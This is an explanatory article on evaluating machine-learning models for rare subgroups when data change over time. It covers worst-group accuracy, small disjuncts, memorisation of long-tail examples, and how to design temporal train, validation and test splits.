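# Evaluating models on rare groups when the data change over time

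## What an average score hides, and how time makes it worse

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. Developers evaluate the model on a test set, which consists of cases with known answers that they kept out of training. They usually report an aggregate score, a single figure averaged over all test cases, such as the percentage the model gets right. This score works well enough when every kind of case is common and next year's cases resemble last year's, but it works badly when a hospital treats a few patients with an unusual subtype of a disease, or when a security firm faces malware written after the firm trained its detector.

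A group, or subpopulation, is a set of cases that share a property, such as a region, a disease subtype or a malware family. The groups that cause trouble are mostly small, because errors tend to be concentrated in rare cases (research on rule learning ties this to "small disjuncts", rules that cover only a few training cases). An aggregate score doesn't show how accuracy differs between groups, and the usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy beside it. As *Change is Hard* (2023) sets out, this is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for each group in the test set. It covers only the groups that somebody listed and measured.

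### Share times error

If the groups do not overlap and together cover every case, the aggregate error is a weighted sum:

aggregate error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

Here p is a group's share of all cases and e is the error rate within that group. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) also describes data as a weighted mixture of domains. It is a benchmark of ten datasets in which training and test data differ in realistic ways.

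Suppose a model handles two groups, a common one that makes up 98% of cases and a rare one that makes up 2%. Some time after launch, the developers measure its performance again.

| Group | Share | Error at launch | Share × error | Error later | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 98% | 3% | 2.94% | 2.5% | 2.45% |
| Rare | 2% | 10% | 0.20% | 40% | 0.80% |
| All cases | 100% | | 3.14% | | 3.25% |

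The rare group's error has quadrupled, but the aggregate error has risen by only 0.11 percentage points. The rare group has a weight of 2%, so a 30-point increase in its error adds only 0.6 points to the aggregate. The model also got slightly better on the common group, which lowers the aggregate by 0.49 points. If the common group's error had fallen to about 2.39%, the aggregate would not have changed.

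With a test set of 10,000 cases, this rise would be indistinguishable from noise, because the standard error of an error rate near 3% is about 0.18 points, larger than the whole change. The rare group has only 200 cases, but its errors jump from 20 to 80, which is far too large an increase to be chance. The average hides this increase, while worst-group accuracy shows it as a fall from 90% to 60%.

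By the same formula, a group with a 2% share can lower the aggregate score by at most two points, even if its accuracy falls from perfect to zero. Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) built almost exactly this situation in *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*. They generated a stream of artificial loan applications, trained a small decision tree on 10,000 of them, and then gradually changed the approval rule for one randomly chosen slice of applicants. With a 2% slice, accuracy inside it fell to zero while overall accuracy fell by about two points. They also ran four standard drift detectors, programs that watch a model's errors for a significant change. All four worked almost perfectly when the slice held roughly 10% of the data or more. None worked satisfactorily on the smallest slices, where they raised no extra false alarms but missed the change.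 The 10% mark is specific to that synthetic stream and its settings, but the cause applies generally, since a small group can have only a small effect on overall accuracy.

Papers differ in which data they use to calculate a group's "share". *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) weights groups by how often they occur in the test distribution, while *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights them by their size in the training data. The two averages agree as long as the mix of groups stays constant. Once a rare group starts to grow, the average with training weights still uses the group's old size.

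### What can change over time

Temporal distribution shift is a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) uses Pₜ(X, Y) for the distribution at time t, where X is the input, such as a patient's record or an image, and Y is the outcome to predict.

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factors into P(X) and P(Y | X), and each can change. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), or how often each kind of input occurs. For example, a clinic may start to see older patients, while patients with the same record still face the same risk. Outcome shift is a change in P(Y | X), or how the outcome depends on the input. In their paper on *dashi*, a software library for studying such shifts in health data, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) give the example of a new treatment that alters the course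 of a disease. Two patients with identical records, one admitted before the treatment was introduced and one after, have different prospects, so a model trained on the earlier data is wrong about the later patient.

Terminology varies between papers. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, call a change in P(Y | X) "outcome shift". Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, call it "concept drift", while Iovine and colleagues use that term for any change in the joint distribution that affects a model's predictions. Many authors add "label shift", a change in how common each outcome is. Label shift comes from dividing the same joint distribution differently, and it generally shows up as some covariate shift together with some outcome shift. These shifts seldom occur alone in real data.

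All of them can happen inside one group without affecting the rest of the data. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions and scores 85% in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but the model could still seriously harm one kind of patient.

### Three ways for a rare group to come to harm

A group's share of cases can grow while the model's error rate on it stays the same. If the rare group in the table grew from 2% to 10% of cases and both groups' error rates stayed as they were at launch, the aggregate error rate would rise from 3.14% to 3.70%. Per 10,000 cases overall, errors in the rare group would rise from 20 to 100. When the input determines group membership, this is covariate shift.

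It may not register even in the aggregate if the test set has gone stale. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, imagine a hospital whose patients are 90% men and which checks a triage model every month on 90 men and 10 women. The model is wrong about 7 of the men and 2 of the women, 9 errors in 100, and the hospital's limit is 10%. Then the population flips to 90% women. The monthly sample keeps its old proportions and still yields 9 errors, while among the patients who now come through the door the rate is about 19 in 100. (Kore and colleagues print 9.8% and 23%, which appear to be ratios of wrong alerts to right ones. The point survives either way.)

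In real data, group shares change more slowly. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on operations performed in 2013 at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and tracked their performance through 2023, using about 1.74 million operations in total. Over that time, women rose from 7.6% of cases to 11.5%. At the start, all three models were more accurate for women than for men, but complications were also less common among women, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. The pneumonia model's sensitivity, the proportion of actual complications it flags, was about 18 points lower for women, though the margin of error was wide because few women had pneumonia. A model can therefore be more accurate for a growing group yet do worse on sensitivity, which matters more.

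The relation between input and outcome can also change within the group. In the artificial loan stream of Giobergia and colleagues, the applicants stay similar and only the approval rule changes, for one subgroup. In real data, the decline is easy to document, but its cause is much harder to identify. Davis and colleagues found that the pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients over the decade, and lost more for Black patients, who made up about 19% of cases. In the 2013 test data, the model had been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so a fairness check at launch would not have shown them at a disadvantage in accuracy.

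A starker example, from 2020, uses satellite images. Koh and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures taken from 2002 to 2013 to sort land and buildings into 62 categories of use. They tested it at new locations, once on pictures from the same years and once on pictures from 2016 onwards.

| Test images | All regions | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same years as training | 59.7% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
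| 2016 onwards | 53.0% | 32.3% | 59.1% |

In the first test, Africa was the second-best region of five, so an evaluator who only broke that score down by region would have worried about Europe or Asia instead. The failure in Africa shows up only when later images are broken down by region. Africa and Oceania both supplied few images, yet Oceania remained the best region in the later test, so a shortage of images cannot fully explain the failure. Koh and colleagues suspect that Africa differed more from the well-covered regions and changed more over the period, though they did not test this. The classifier is old, but newer models also lose accuracy over time. Iovine and colleagues retrained models on a time-indexed version of these images. A model that they kept updating up to a given year and then froze held at least 60% of the accuracy of a freshly trained one for an average of about five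 years within a six-year window.

Finally, the group may not have existed during training. Its training share in the formula is then zero, and no amount of data from the training period can be used to estimate the error on it. Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken in a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020, and a model that detects fourteen findings, which did not include COVID-19. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, radiologists could see the difference in the images at once, but the model's aggregate score hardly changed. That score averaged the AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a finding above a random patient without it) over the fourteen findings, so it had no term for COVID-19.

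A smaller change, such as a new scanner or satellite sensor, also alters the inputs within an existing group, which in effect creates a new subgroup.

### Why a random split misses all of this

People usually make a test set by shuffling all available cases and setting aside a fraction, say 30%. The training and test parts then have the same mix of dates, so a group that grew over the years has the same share in both. If the group's relation to the outcome changed halfway through, the model trains on examples of both the old relation and the new one. It also trains on kinds of cases that first appeared only last year. If a new malware family has 1,000 samples, about 700 of them go into the training part. The score on the other 300 then measures how well the model handles a family it has trained on, whereas a detector in use on the day the family first appeared had trained on none of its samples.

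In the satellite experiment, Koh and colleagues also trained a classifier on an equally large set of images, half of them from 2013 to 2018. Its worst-region accuracy on the later images was 48.6%, against 32.3% for the classifier trained only on earlier years. A random split across all the years would have tested something close to the mixed-year classifier, whereas a deployed model has only earlier years to train on.

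Holzinger and Colletti point out that a model can score well on held-out data from the training distribution and still fail on future data. When they compared model types, those with the highest accuracy on data from the training period tended to lose it fastest, so choosing a model by its random-split score can mean choosing the one whose accuracy drops most over time. *TabReD* (2024) likewise found that the ranking of models on tabular data changed between random and time-based splits. The alternative is a temporal split, in which every test case is later than every training case, but no split can reveal a change that happens after the records end. A lower score on later data also doesn't prove that the model is out of date. Iovine and colleagues point out that the later cases may simply be harder for any model, and separating the two explanations takes further analysis of the decline.

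### What an evaluator has to decide

The evaluator makes several choices before computing any results, and each narrows the next. The first is where to divide the data in time, which depends on how the model will be used and how long it will run without retraining. Next, the evaluator chooses which groups matter and the smallest group to report separately. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends fixing that minimum in advance on clinical grounds. Singh and colleagues ask a domain expert to set it together with the smallest decline worth acting on, because alarms over negligible shifts exhaust the people who receive them. The evaluator then chooses the score, which can affect the conclusion, as it did for women in the veterans' data, where accuracy and sensitivity led to opposite conclusions. After these choices, the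 evaluator computes the results, looks for groups missing from the list, and investigates why a weak group is weak and how to fix it. Someone who chooses the groups after seeing the results will always find a bad one, because among many small groups a few score badly by chance.

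## Why errors gather in rare cases

Many learning programs express what they learn as a list of alternatives. *Small Disjuncts*, a research summary from Fordham University, gives the example of a program that learns that a day is "nice" if it is warm with no rain or hot with a breeze. Each alternative is called a disjunct, because an "or" statement is a disjunction. In a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, every endpoint (or leaf) is a disjunct. A disjunct's size is the number of training cases it classifies correctly, so a small disjunct correctly classifies only a few.

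In *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, Holte, Acker and Porter (1989) showed that small disjuncts are wrong far more often than large ones. In one of their examples, ID3, an early decision-tree program, learned a set of rules for a chess endgame. Disjuncts of size five or less covered 12% of the cases but produced 57% of the errors.

Weiss (1995), in *Learning with Rare Cases and Small Disjuncts*, distinguished rare cases from small disjuncts. A rare case is a kind of case that occurs infrequently in the population, whichever model is trained, while a small disjunct exists only inside a trained model. Both rare cases and errors in the data tend to produce small disjuncts, but the disjuncts produced by errors correspond to nothing real. Evaluators care about the rare cases, since those are the patients or the malware families. Early researchers counted disjuncts because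 it is possible to list a model's leaves but not the rare cases in a real population.

### Five ways to get a rare case wrong

Weiss got around this by inventing a population in which he knew what was rare. Each case has five attributes that are either 0 or 1, which makes 32 possible cases. He used two rules to assign the class. Under the parity rule, the class depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Under the voting rule, it depends on whether 0s or 1s are in the majority. He then made some of the 32 cases much more common than others:

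| Band | Distinct cases | Frequency of each | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 in 96 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 in 96 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 in 96 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 in 96 | 1/6 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 in 96 | 1/6 |

Each case in band 5 is rare, but together they make up a sixth of the population. Weiss trained C4.5, a successor to ID3, usually on 1,000 cases drawn from this mix, and tested it on each band separately. He switched off pruning, which removes branches supported by little evidence, because it might have hidden the small disjuncts.

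Holte and colleagues had attributed the errors in rare cases to learner bias. Programs such as ID3 tend to choose the most general rule that fits the training cases. If hundreds of cases support a rule, a condition that the program left out is probably irrelevant. With only three cases, there is too little evidence to judge, and the rule extends to inputs for which there is no evidence. Weiss instead studied four causes in the data.

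Attribute noise means errors in the recorded inputs, such as a mistyped laboratory value. In Weiss's example, case 11111 occurs 100 times as often as case 01111. Suppose the training data hold 10,000 of the common case and 100 of the rare one, and noise flips each attribute with a probability of 2%. About 184 of the common cases will then read 01111, while only about 90 of the genuine 01111s will still read correctly. If the two cases belong to different classes, as they do under parity, the program learns the wrong class for 01111 and misclassifies every genuine 01111 that is recorded correctly. This is still a reasonable choice for average accuracy, because about two in three inputs that read 01111 are corrupted 11111s.

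A missing attribute has a similar effect, even without noise. If nobody recorded the first attribute, 11111 and 01111 both appear as 1111, and the program learns whichever class is more frequent. Under parity, the two cases in such a pair always have opposite classes, so the program always gets the rarer one wrong. Under voting, they have opposite classes in only 6 of the 16 pairs, so the program gets fewer rare cases wrong.

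Class noise, or wrong labels, can leave most copies of a rare case mislabeled, though it doesn't make one case look like another. If each label has a 40% chance of being wrong, the chance that most are wrong is about 17% for a case with 10 copies and practically zero for one with 1,000.

A small training set may not contain the rare case. In a sample of 125, a given band 5 case has about a 27% chance of never appearing. Weiss measured a 26.25% error rate on that band under parity, close to what we would expect if the tree got the missing cases wrong and the others right.

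| Condition | Rule | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attribute removed | Parity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 85% |
| First attribute removed | Voting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 30% class noise in training | Voting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 40% class noise in training | Voting | 0% | 0% | 10% | 17.5% | 36.25% |
| Only 125 training cases | Parity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 26.25% |
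| Only 125 training cases | Voting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 15% |

Class noise did little harm until about 30% of the labels were wrong, though Weiss noted that the threshold might be lower with fewer than 1,000 training cases. The same 16 cases are equally rare under the parity and voting rules, but the error on them is much higher under parity. Changing one attribute always reverses the parity class, so a rare case's nearest neighbours all have the opposite class, whereas under voting they often have the same class.

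### The parity experiment

In his main parity experiment, Weiss flipped each attribute with 5% probability in both the training and test data, and averaged five runs. The error rates for bands 1 to 5 were 15.53%, 16.67%, 20.30%, 22.86% and 36.01%.

He also introduced the error factor, a statistic that describes where errors fall inside a model. At disjunct size n, it is the percentage of all errors that come from disjuncts of size n or less, divided by the percentage of all test cases that those disjuncts classify. A value of 2 means these disjuncts make twice as many errors as they would if size made no difference. For the chess rules of Holte and colleagues, the error factor at size five is 57/12, or nearly 5. In Weiss's parity population, it was above 1 for small disjuncts. When he repeated the experiment on a control population in which all 32 cases were equally common, the error rate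 stayed constant across disjunct sizes.

The overall error was 21.08% with rare cases and 20.06% in the control population, a difference of about one point. The difference is small because most of the damage was a transfer of errors from common cases to rare ones, which barely changes the average. A rule that computed parity perfectly would still be wrong whenever noise flipped an odd number of the five attributes, which happens about 20.5% of the time in every band. The tree did better than that on bands 1 and 2. Where it had learned the common case's class for a rare neighbour, it classified the corrupted common cases correctly but misclassified the genuine rare cases.

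Weiss then applied the noise to only one of the two data sets. With 5% noise in the training data and clean test data, the error rate was 6.33% with rare cases and zero without them, so the rare cases accounted for all of the error. With noise only in the test data, the two populations had nearly the same error rate (21.29% and 20.62%). Noisy test inputs add many errors everywhere, which can hide how badly a model has learned its rare cases.

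At high noise, rare cases were no longer the main difficulty. With 10% noise in both data sets, the error was 32.34% with rare cases and 35.76% in the control population. With 20% noise, it was 41.09% and 48.98%. By then, large disjuncts produced a greater share of the errors. Weiss explains the reversal by arguing that when a population includes some very common cases, the program can still do well on those. If errors are spread evenly over common and rare cases, the data may be noisy throughout.

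These findings all depend on an artificial population and one model of noise, as Weiss acknowledged. He also pointed out that rarity is relative. In a population made up entirely of rare cases, the same causes would not concentrate errors in any particular cases.

### The same tree after a shift

The band errors make it possible to work out what happens when the mix of cases changes and the classifier does not. Suppose band 5 grows from a sixth of all cases to half, and the other bands shrink in proportion. Multiplying share by error, as before, gives:

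| Band | Error | Share before | Share × error | Share after | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.53% | 1/3 | 5.2% | 1/5 | 3.1% |
| 2 | 16.67% | 1/6 | 2.8% | 1/10 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 20.30% | 1/6 | 3.4% | 1/10 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 22.86% | 1/6 | 3.8% | 1/10 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 36.01% | 1/6 | 6.0% | 1/2 | 18.0% |
| All | | | 21.2% | | 27.1% |

The weighted error before the shift agrees with the 21.08% that Weiss measured. After the shift, which is pure covariate shift, the same classifier errs on about 27.1% of cases, although its error rate in each band is unchanged. Band 5's share of all errors rises from 28% to about two thirds.

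Retraining on the new mix would probably help band 5, because its cases would no longer be rare. Each would make up 1 case in 32, the same as in Weiss's control population. But each case in band 4 would fall from 1 in 48 to 1 in 80 and become the rarest kind. Retraining can move the problem to a different group, so the group that was weakest last year may not be the weakest this year.

### Real data sets and early remedies

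Two trees and 32 invented cases are weak evidence about real data. In *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, Weiss later trained C4.5 and a rule-learning program called Ripper on 30 real data sets. He summarised each result as an "error concentration", which runs from −1, when all errors come from the largest disjuncts, to +1, when all come from the smallest. The average was 0.471 for C4.5 and 0.445 for Ripper. For C4.5 the values ranged from 0.040 to 0.874, so in some data sets the errors were barely concentrated in the small disjuncts.

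Error concentration was high on the data sets where the programs did well. Whenever the overall error rate was below 12%, the concentration was above 0.50. On one of these sets, congressional voting records, C4.5 had an overall error rate of 6.9%, and disjuncts of size four or less accounted for 73% of its errors but only 5.1% of its correct answers. Concentration also rose with more training data. When Weiss increased the share of each data set used for training from 10% to 90%, the average error rate fell from 23.4% to 18.4% and the average concentration rose from 0.347 to 0.471. With the extra data, the programs learned the common cases almost perfectly, so most of the remaining errors were in rare cases. A model with a good aggregate score therefore needs closer checking on small groups.

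Errors also gather in rare classes, which are not the same as rare cases, since a rare case can belong to a common class, as an unusual form of a common disease does. Weiss and Foster Provost had found that models misclassify examples of the minority class much more often than examples of the majority class, and that predictions of the minority class are also wrong more often. Disjuncts that predict the minority class tend to be small. Part of the reason they have more errors is that fewer cases belong to the class they predict. If nine cases in ten belong to the majority class, a leaf that predicts the minority class at random is wrong 90% of the time, while one that predicts the majority class is wrong 10% of the time. To measure how much class imbalance contributes to error concentration, Weiss compared 26 data sets in their natural proportions with balanced versions of the same size.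 Balancing lowered the average error concentration from 0.496 to 0.396, so class imbalance explains part of the effect, but most of it remains when the classes are equal.

Early remedies were disappointing. Holte and colleagues found that deleting small disjuncts and letting larger ones take over their cases made those cases even more likely to be misclassified. They also tried making small disjuncts as specific as possible by adding every condition that their training cases shared. The small disjuncts became much more accurate but covered fewer cases. The large disjuncts took over the rest and made more errors, so the overall error hardly changed.

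In 1994, Kai Ming Ting used C4.5 to classify cases that fell into large disjuncts and an instance-based learner, which copies the answer from the most similar training case, to classify those that fell into small ones. He defined "small" in several ways. When it meant the smallest disjuncts that together cover 30% of the training cases, the combination did better on 9 data sets and marginally worse on 3, according to Fordham University's summary. But Ting used the test data to pick the definitions that gave the best results and reported only those, so the gain is probably overstated.

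Ordinary pruning lowered C4.5's average error on Weiss's thirty data sets from 18.4% to 17.5%. Weiss calculated that the error would fall to 13.5% if the smallest disjuncts, which together cover 20% of the training cases, were as accurate as the rest. Nobody knows whether any method could achieve this, but the comparison indicates how much room for improvement remains after pruning.

There is evidence that pruning is the wrong approach for language. In *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel removed untypical examples from the memory of an instance-based learner on four tasks, including pronouncing written words and tagging parts of speech. Accuracy tended to fall. Decision trees often did worse than the learner that kept every example, and the more they abstracted away from exceptions, the more accuracy they lost. To explain these results,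 Daelemans and colleagues argue that exceptions in language come in small families, so a stored exception is often useful again, and that their methods could not reliably tell real exceptions from mistakes in the data.

### Do neural networks have the same problem?

Neural networks have no leaves to count, as Weiss and Hirsh acknowledged in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*. They argued that the effect comes mainly from the data, because C4.5 and Ripper had their ten highest error concentrations on the same ten data sets. But they also conceded that a concept with many rare cases when written as a list of alternatives might have none when expressed in another form. Networks don't represent concepts as such lists, so they may escape the problem.

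In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) gave a reason to think that they don't. He said that a model has memorised an example's recorded label if it gives that label after training on a data set that includes the example, but would be unlikely to give it after training on the same data without the example. This definition doesn't refer to disjuncts, so it applies to any learning method.

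Feldman argued that a model may *have* to memorise in order to be accurate. Many real data sets have a long tail, meaning a large number of kinds that are each very infrequent. Suppose 200 kinds each make up 0.1% of a population, so that together they make up 20%, and a developer draws 1,000 training examples. On average about 74 of these kinds will appear exactly once. If they have little in common with anything else, a model can get them right in future only by fitting those single examples. A model that ignores every example it has met only once gives up on 7.4% of all future cases. (About as many kinds will not appear in the training data at all, and memorisation can't help with those.)

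A single odd example may be a mistake rather than a member of a rare group. According to *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable during training from a useful example of a rare group. A model that fits one will fit the other. Daelemans and colleagues had this problem with exceptions. It also means that a developer who cleans a data set by deleting whatever looks odd may delete a rare group.

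Feldman's theory has some empirical support. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), Feldman and Zhang confirmed it for image classification, and later work did so for language. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) is, by its own account, the first such test on language tasks. The survey also cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical conditions hold for more typical data sets, and that when many labels are wrong, memorising them can make a model worse. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument, suggesting that memorised rare examples also help a model with new combinations of rare features.

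Developers usually train networks to minimise the average loss, which gives rare examples little weight. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) showed in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* that, under some conditions, a few rare examples are enough for good accuracy on new rare cases, provided the model fits all of them.

### Rare constructions and rare facts

Models can also get rare cases right without memorising them, and the best evidence for this comes from grammar. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied the English construction in "a beautiful five days", where a singular article comes before a plural noun. They trained small language models on a 100-million-word text collection, in which they found 2,448 instances of the construction, about 0.02% of the utterances. They tested the models on sentences that had not occurred in training.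 A model passed an item only if it scored the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" or the phrase without its article. Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time.

The models passed about 70% of the items. Misra and Mahowald then removed all 2,448 instances of the construction from the training text and trained new models, which still passed 47%. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words scored zero, so familiar short word sequences don't explain the result. Misra and Mahowald also replaced the construction throughout the text with an ungrammatical one ("five beautiful a days"). Models trained on thousands of these passed only 37% of the matching tests, which is lower than the 47% that other models scored on the real construction without having seen it.

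Models probably learn the unseen construction from related phrases that are much more common, such as "a few days is all we need", which also treats a plural phrase as singular. When Misra and Mahowald removed these phrases from the training data as well as the direct examples, the construction became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing an equal amount of other text did not have the same effect. Direct examples still matter, since removing them lowered the score by 23 points, and varied examples helped more than repetitive ones.

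So the models learned rare cases partly from similar common ones. Weiss's two rules also differ in this respect, since a rare case resembles common cases of its own class under voting and cases of the opposite class under parity. The number of training examples from a group is therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy on it. A model may classify a rare variant of a common case correctly, but it risks misclassifying an exception to the common pattern. This would fit the results on Koh and colleagues' satellite images, where accuracy fell sharply in Africa but not in Oceania.

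A rarely mentioned fact is nearly a pure exception. The rules of grammar connect "a beautiful five days" to other phrases, but nothing connects the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century official to the birthplaces of other officials. By Feldman's argument, a language model can state that birthplace reliably only if the model has stored it from the few documents that mention it, or if the system can look it up. A model may therefore write fluently about a subject but be unreliable on its details, so evaluators can learn little about either ability by testing the other.

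Misra and Mahowald also tested two larger models, GPT-2 XL (2019) and Llama-2-7B (2023), both now several generations old. They passed 78% and 83% of the items, compared with 70% for the paper's own small models. The gain is modest given how much more text the larger models were trained on, and the scoring method differed slightly. The paper had no common construction for comparison, so the size of the gap between common and rare cases in larger models remains unknown.

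Scale might also improve every group without closing the gap, because a larger collection of text contains more examples of last year's rare facts but also adds new facts that it mentions only once. Weiss saw a similar effect in decision trees, where more data improved the large disjuncts but also produced many new small ones. His thirty data sets are very different from the text used to train modern language models, and the question is still open for networks as large as those.

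## Splitting the data by time

An evaluator who splits data by time has to choose several dates. A careless choice can make the model look worse than it will be in practice or let it train on information from the future. Even a date that divides the whole data set sensibly may leave all of a rare group on one side.

### Choosing the dates

The dates of the split should match how people will use the model. Suppose a hospital plans to train a model on records up to the end of December, start using it in March and replace it a year later. A faithful test follows the same schedule on older data, using records up to the end of December 2022 for training and cases from March 2023 to February 2024 for testing. A later cutoff, or end of the training period, provides more and newer training data but leaves a shorter period of data for testing.

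The evaluator should fix the cutoff before seeing any scores. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) deliberately used scores to choose the cutoffs for *Wild-Time*, a benchmark built from five collections of dated records (yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital admissions, news headlines and titles of research papers). For each collection, they tried cutoffs that put between 40% and 80% of the data in the training period and kept the one with the largest gap between accuracy on the training years and accuracy afterwards. They also included only data on which accuracy fell substantially. These choices suit a benchmark meant to be hard, but they make the measured declines larger than a typical cutoff on typical data would give.

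A gap between the last training case and the first test case allows for delays in learning outcomes and putting a model into use. One hospital task is to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 15 days, so nobody knows the outcome for a patient discharged on 30 December until the middle of January. A model trained on 31 December could not have used that record. Developers also need time to train, approve and install a model.

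For malware the delay can be much longer. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 8,172 malicious Android apps whose families security analysts had named in published reports. They compared each report's date with the date the app was first submitted to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Only 28.6% of the apps appeared in a report within 90 days, and 28.3% took more than a year. If an evaluator splits these apps by submission date and ignores the delay, the model trains on family names that no analyst had yet published. The gap between the training and test data should match the real delay, because a longer gap unfairly withholds the newest training cases, which tend to resemble the test cases most.

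The test window should be at least as long as the period for which the model will run, and it should cover whole cycles, such as full weeks or years. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found weekly and yearly patterns in many tabular data sets, such as delivery times and weather records. If training covers a full year and testing covers only the winter, the evaluator can't separate the effect of the season from the effect of the model's age.

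A longer window also catches more rare cases. If a group makes up 0.1% of the population, a test set of 1,000 cases has about a 37% chance of containing none of it, while with 5,000 cases the chance is below 1%. (This assumes that cases arrive independently. Outbreaks and malware campaigns come in bursts, so the real risk of missing a group is higher.)

An average over a long window can hide poor results in part of it, so Yao and colleagues also report the worst single period. A standard model trained on portraits up to 1970 averaged 79.5% accuracy from 1971 to 2013, but only 63.1% in its worst year. The decline was not steady. Models did better on portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, so a short test window in the 1990s would have missed the worst results.

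A single cutoff needs only one training run and is easy to describe, but the result may not hold for other cutoff dates. With rolling windows, the developer trains on data up to one date, tests on the next few periods, then moves the cutoff forward and repeats. Yao and colleagues also used rolling windows, testing on the ten years after each cutoff for portraits and the three years after it for headlines. Rolling windows give the developer more chances to test on a group that appears only in some periods. But each cutoff needs its own training run, and results from neighbouring cutoffs are not independent, because they share most of their training data and often some test cases. If the developer changes the model after seeing the results from one window, that window is no longer unseen data for the changed model.

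The evaluator should report the dates used to split the data and the number of cases in each part. For their satellite task, Yao and colleagues give 2015 as the end of training in the main text and 2013 in the appendix, but the yearly counts add up to a training set that ends with 2012.

### Where the validation data come from

Developers also hold some cases, called validation data, out of training to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They usually train on the oldest records, validate on the next oldest and test on the newest. Cai and Ye tried this on the *TabReD* data sets and found that models did better when the records from before the test period were divided at random into training and validation sets. The test data came later in both arrangements, so the random division did not leak any test cases.

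They traced the difference to two causes. The first is training lag, which occurs when the newest records before the test go into validation, so the model never trains on them. With the validation and test sets held constant, a training period closer to the test improved scores by 1.62% on average over three models. The gain was 2.19% for a model that predicts by looking up similar training cases, since it otherwise has no recent cases to look up. The second cause is validation bias. If the validation cases come from just after the training period and the test cases from much later, the developer picks the model that copes best with a small shift. Making the gap between training and validation more similar to the gap between training and test improved scores by 0.59%. All these figures are relative changes in AUROC or prediction error, not percentage points of accuracy.

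Cai and Ye therefore propose using the oldest records for validation and training on everything else up to the cutoff. Older records can serve this purpose because, in their data, the difference between two periods depended mostly on how far apart they were, regardless of which came first. Moving the validation set from after the training period to before it lowered performance by 0.91%, less than the gain from removing the lag. The complete arrangement outperformed the usual temporal split by 2.18%, compared with 2.17% for the random split.

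The two splits differ more in stability. Compared with the usual split, the standard deviation of the scores rose by an average of 16.7% under the proposed split and 153.8% under the random one. Two tree-based models, XGBoost and LightGBM, raised the second average considerably, with increases of 456% and 616%. For three of the eleven models, the scores varied less under the random split than under the proposed one.

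Neither average covers rare groups separately. A group that appeared last year has no cases among the oldest records, so the proposed validation set cannot help a developer choose settings that suit it. The developer can instead choose the settings on held-out cases and then retrain on all the data up to the cutoff, as Yao and colleagues did. This removes the lag, but the developer must fix the length of the final training run in advance because no validation set is left to show when to stop.

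### How later information gets in

Even when the dates are correct, the same item can occur on both sides of the cutoff, such as an app repackaged under a new name or a building photographed twice. In the satellite data, each part of the split uses different locations, so a model can't do well by recognising a place. The hospital data treat each admission as a separate record, so a patient admitted in 2012 and again in 2015 may appear in both the training and test sets. This may not be an error, since real hospitals also see patients return. But a good score on returning patients is weak evidence of how well the model does on new ones, so the evaluator should score the two groups separately.

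Some inputs don't exist yet when the prediction has to be made, and no choice of cutoff can fix that. Yao and colleagues predict deaths in hospital from the diagnosis and treatment codes of the same stay. Hospitals usually finalise such codes for billing after the patient has left or died. If that was the case here, a model that needs them could not be used during the stay.

Preparing the data can leak information from later years in subtler ways. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gathered just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They describe each app by 4,561 features, such as the permissions it requests, and appear to have selected these features using the training portions of all years together. A detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 then uses features selected partly using apps from a decade later. The effect is probably small, because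 a detector can learn little from a feature that hardly occurs in its training data, but a strict test would select features using the training years alone.

Labels also change over time. Bai and colleagues report that about 19% of the family labels in Drebin, an older malware collection, changed when researchers scanned its apps a second time. The evaluator should train the model on the labels as they stood at the cutoff, because a developer at that date had no others, and test it against the latest and best labels.

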